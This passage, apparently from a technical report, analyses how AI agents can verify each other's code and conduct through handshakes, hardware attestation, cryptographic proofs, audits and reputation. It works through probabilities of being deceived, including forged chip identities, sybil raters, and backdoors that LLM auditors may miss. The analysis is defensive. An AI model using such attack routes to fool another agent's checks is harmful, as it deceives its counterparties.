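The next table covers every pair of schemes in all three senses. The entries about Dai's model and joint simulation rest on proofs, and most of the others are judgements based on how the schemes work.

| Pair | Can one be built from the other? | What evidence can pass between them? | Can one do the other's job through incentives? |
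|---|---|---|---|
| Handshake and supervised construction | No | Watching shows that the displayed code is real | Yes, in Dai's model |
| Handshake and attestation | No | A report identifies the code to analyse | No |
| Handshake and computation proof | No | A proof shows that the handshake program chose the move | No |
| Handshake and audit | Partly: an auditor's prediction can replace a formal proof | An audit can find bugs in the proof checker | No |
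| Handshake and reputation | No | Very little | Yes, if joint simulation replaces the handshake |
| Supervised construction and attestation | Yes: a sealed machine could sign reports, and an enclave could host a joint program | Inspections support the chip maker's word | No |
| Supervised construction and computation proof | Partly: witnesses could accept the machine's signed outputs | A proof shows that the machine ran the agreed program | No |
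| Supervised construction and audit | No | An audit predicts what the installed program will do | No |
| Supervised construction and reputation | No | Witnesses' records show whom to believe | Partly: future trade can deter hidden copies |
| Attestation and computation proof | One way: an attested run can serve as a proof | A TEE can protect the notary in a web proof | No |
| Attestation and audit | No | A report shows which auditor ran, and an audit what the measured program does | No |
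| Attestation and reputation | No | Chip identifiers limit extra names, and a maker's record supports its chips | Partly: A may run the agreed program to protect its record |
| Computation proof and audit | Partly: a proof can show that hidden code passed an analysis tool | An audit predicts what the program does on other inputs | No |
| Computation proof and reputation | No | Proof of real work makes a rating more credible | Partly: A may compute honestly to protect its record |
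| Audit and reputation | No | Auditors need good records, and a record is a kind of test | Partly: fear of losing trade can replace a prediction |

Few of the schemes can be built from one another, but nearly every pair is linked by evidence. Some are also linked by incentives, and most of those links involve reputation.

### The circle of evidence

Some of these links form a circle. In the diagram, each arrow points from a scheme or assumption to something that supports B's belief in it.

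```
handshake → attestation → chip maker's honesty → reputation
                 ↑                                   ↓
                 └───────── lasting identities ──────┘
```

A handshake needs an execution claim, which attestation can support. Attestation depends on the chip maker, which B may judge by its reputation. If that reputation consists of ratings from other agents, B needs to know that one operator hasn't written them all, so each rater needs a lasting identity. The registry might link those identities to chips, because chips cost money, but it would then rely on attestation to identify the chips.

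Richer identities increase this dependence. According to *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026), an agent's identity should tie together its operator, service address, software version, authority to spend money, permitted tasks and past behaviour. B would need attestation, or something similar, to check the software version.

#### The case that the circle is vicious

An attacker who has extracted a signing key and can forge any chip identity can create a thousand raters with valid identities and have them all praise the chip maker's security. The ratings then support trust in the chips, and trust in the chips supports accepting the raters' identities, but neither is evidence that the chips are secure.

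Suppose B thinks there is a 60% chance that a maker's chips are sound. It then finds many good ratings from agents with attested identities. If the chips are sound, B would expect such ratings with probability 0.9. If they are broken, the attacker can supply equally good ratings, so the probability is again 0.9. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the chips are sound is

0.6 × 0.9 / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.9) = 0.6

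The ratings have taught B nothing. Adding more attested raters wouldn't help, because the attacker could forge those too.

#### The case that the links support one another

The real links also receive evidence from outside the circle. A chip maker is a company with an address and a legal identity that an agent can't copy. Independent researchers buy its chips and try to break them, which is how the attacks of 2025 and 2026 became public. Their findings didn't depend on any agent's rating. B also eventually learns whether A paid.

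Suppose a laboratory that B trusts tries to break the chips and fails. The probability of failure is 0.9 if the chips are sound and 0.3 if they are not, so B's estimate that they are sound rises from 60% to 0.54/(0.54 + 0.12), or about 82%. This outside evidence gives B better grounds for believing attested identities, and therefore the ratings from those identities.

Wheeler's comparison of compilers also shows that doubtful sources can support one another, as long as they are unlikely to share the same backdoor.

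The case for mutual support is stronger when outside evidence reaches B before B has much to lose. In a long series of small trades, B sees the results and can stop early. Before one large deal with a stranger, B may have only evidence that the stranger could have produced. The circle then protects B no better than the weakest link the stranger can forge.

B's own machine is outside the circle, but all the evidence passes through it, so other agents can't make up for malware there by sending more evidence.

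### Combining checks

Combining two schemes may give B new abilities or a second source of evidence for the same claim. Allen and colleagues point out that a TEE can keep a program secret, which a blockchain doesn't do by itself. They also note that a blockchain can stay available when individual operators try to stop it. A system that needs both abilities can fail if either component fails.

Suppose B relies on four assumptions: the chip isolates A's program, the signing key is secret, the reference value is right, and the program cooperates. If each holds independently with probability 0.95, all four hold with probability

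0.95⁴ ≈ 0.81

This is enough for the standard Prisoner's Dilemma, where B's threshold for cooperating is one half, but not if being cheated would harm B so badly that it raises the threshold to 0.9.

B can do better if a second, independent source supports the same claim. If each source fails with probability 0.05, and B is deceived only when both fail, the probability of deception is

0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, or 0.25%

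Cryptographers have a formal version of this result. *Universally Composable Secure Computation with Corrupted Tokens* (Chandran, Chongchitmate and colleagues, 2017) extends Katz's tokens to the case where manufacturers may be dishonest. With n tokens, the construction stays secure even if an attacker has corrupted n − 1 of them.

A second source strengthens only the assumption it supports. If B backs up one of its four assumptions, the probability that all four hold rises from 0.81 to 0.95³ × 0.9975, or about 0.86, which is still too low for the riskier deal. Backing up all four would raise it to 0.99. The assumption about A's behaviour is probably the hardest to back up, since two language models that audit the same code may well miss the same backdoor.

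Requiring two checks also excludes more honest agents. If each check independently rejects 5% of them by mistake, the two together reject 9.75%.

Both checks must also cover the same program. An attestation report might identify the ordinary version of A's language model, while a cryptographic proof covers an integer version. *FlashProve-Next* notes that the two versions diverge in long outputs and when two possible tokens are nearly tied, and that an honest provider can't produce a proof when they do. To get two sources of evidence for one claim, A would have to run the integer version inside the enclave.

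#### Shared weaknesses

The figure of 0.25% is correct only if the two sources fail independently. Suppose each still fails with probability 0.05, but part of that risk comes from a flaw that defeats both at once. Let s be the probability of the shared flaw, and r the probability that a source fails for its own reasons when the flaw is absent. Then

P(both fail) = s + (1 − s)r², where r = (0.05 − s)/(1 − s)

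| Probability of a shared flaw | Probability that both sources fail |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.25% |
| 1% | 1.2% |
| 4% | 4.0% |
| 5% | 5% |

A 1% chance of a shared flaw makes deception more than four times as likely. If the two sources share all of their risk, adding the second does not reduce it.

Machines from different makers can share weaknesses that are easy to overlook. *Verifiable Off-Chain Governance* (2025) warns that a single TEE concentrates trust in one device and its manufacturer, so B might require evidence from both an Intel and an AMD machine. But both makers left freshness out of their server memory encryption, and DDRop interferes with both. If the two machines are in the same building, one dishonest technician could also reach both.

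Combining attestation with a cryptographic proof is more promising, because attacks on chips don't weaken the mathematics of the proof. *NanoZK* describes the two approaches as composable. But its proofs and the elliptic-curve signatures on Intel and AMD attestation reports both rely on discrete logarithm problems being hard to solve, so a large quantum computer or a single mathematical breakthrough could defeat both. A proof system based only on hash functions would share fewer assumptions with those signatures.

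Every check that runs on B's own machine shares that machine's weaknesses. If there is a 2% chance that malware controls the machine, adding checks there can't reduce B's risk of being deceived below 2%. B's owner could repeat the checks on a second machine of a different make and let B act only if the results agree. The two machines would need separate administrators and separate sources of software updates, or the same malware could infect both.
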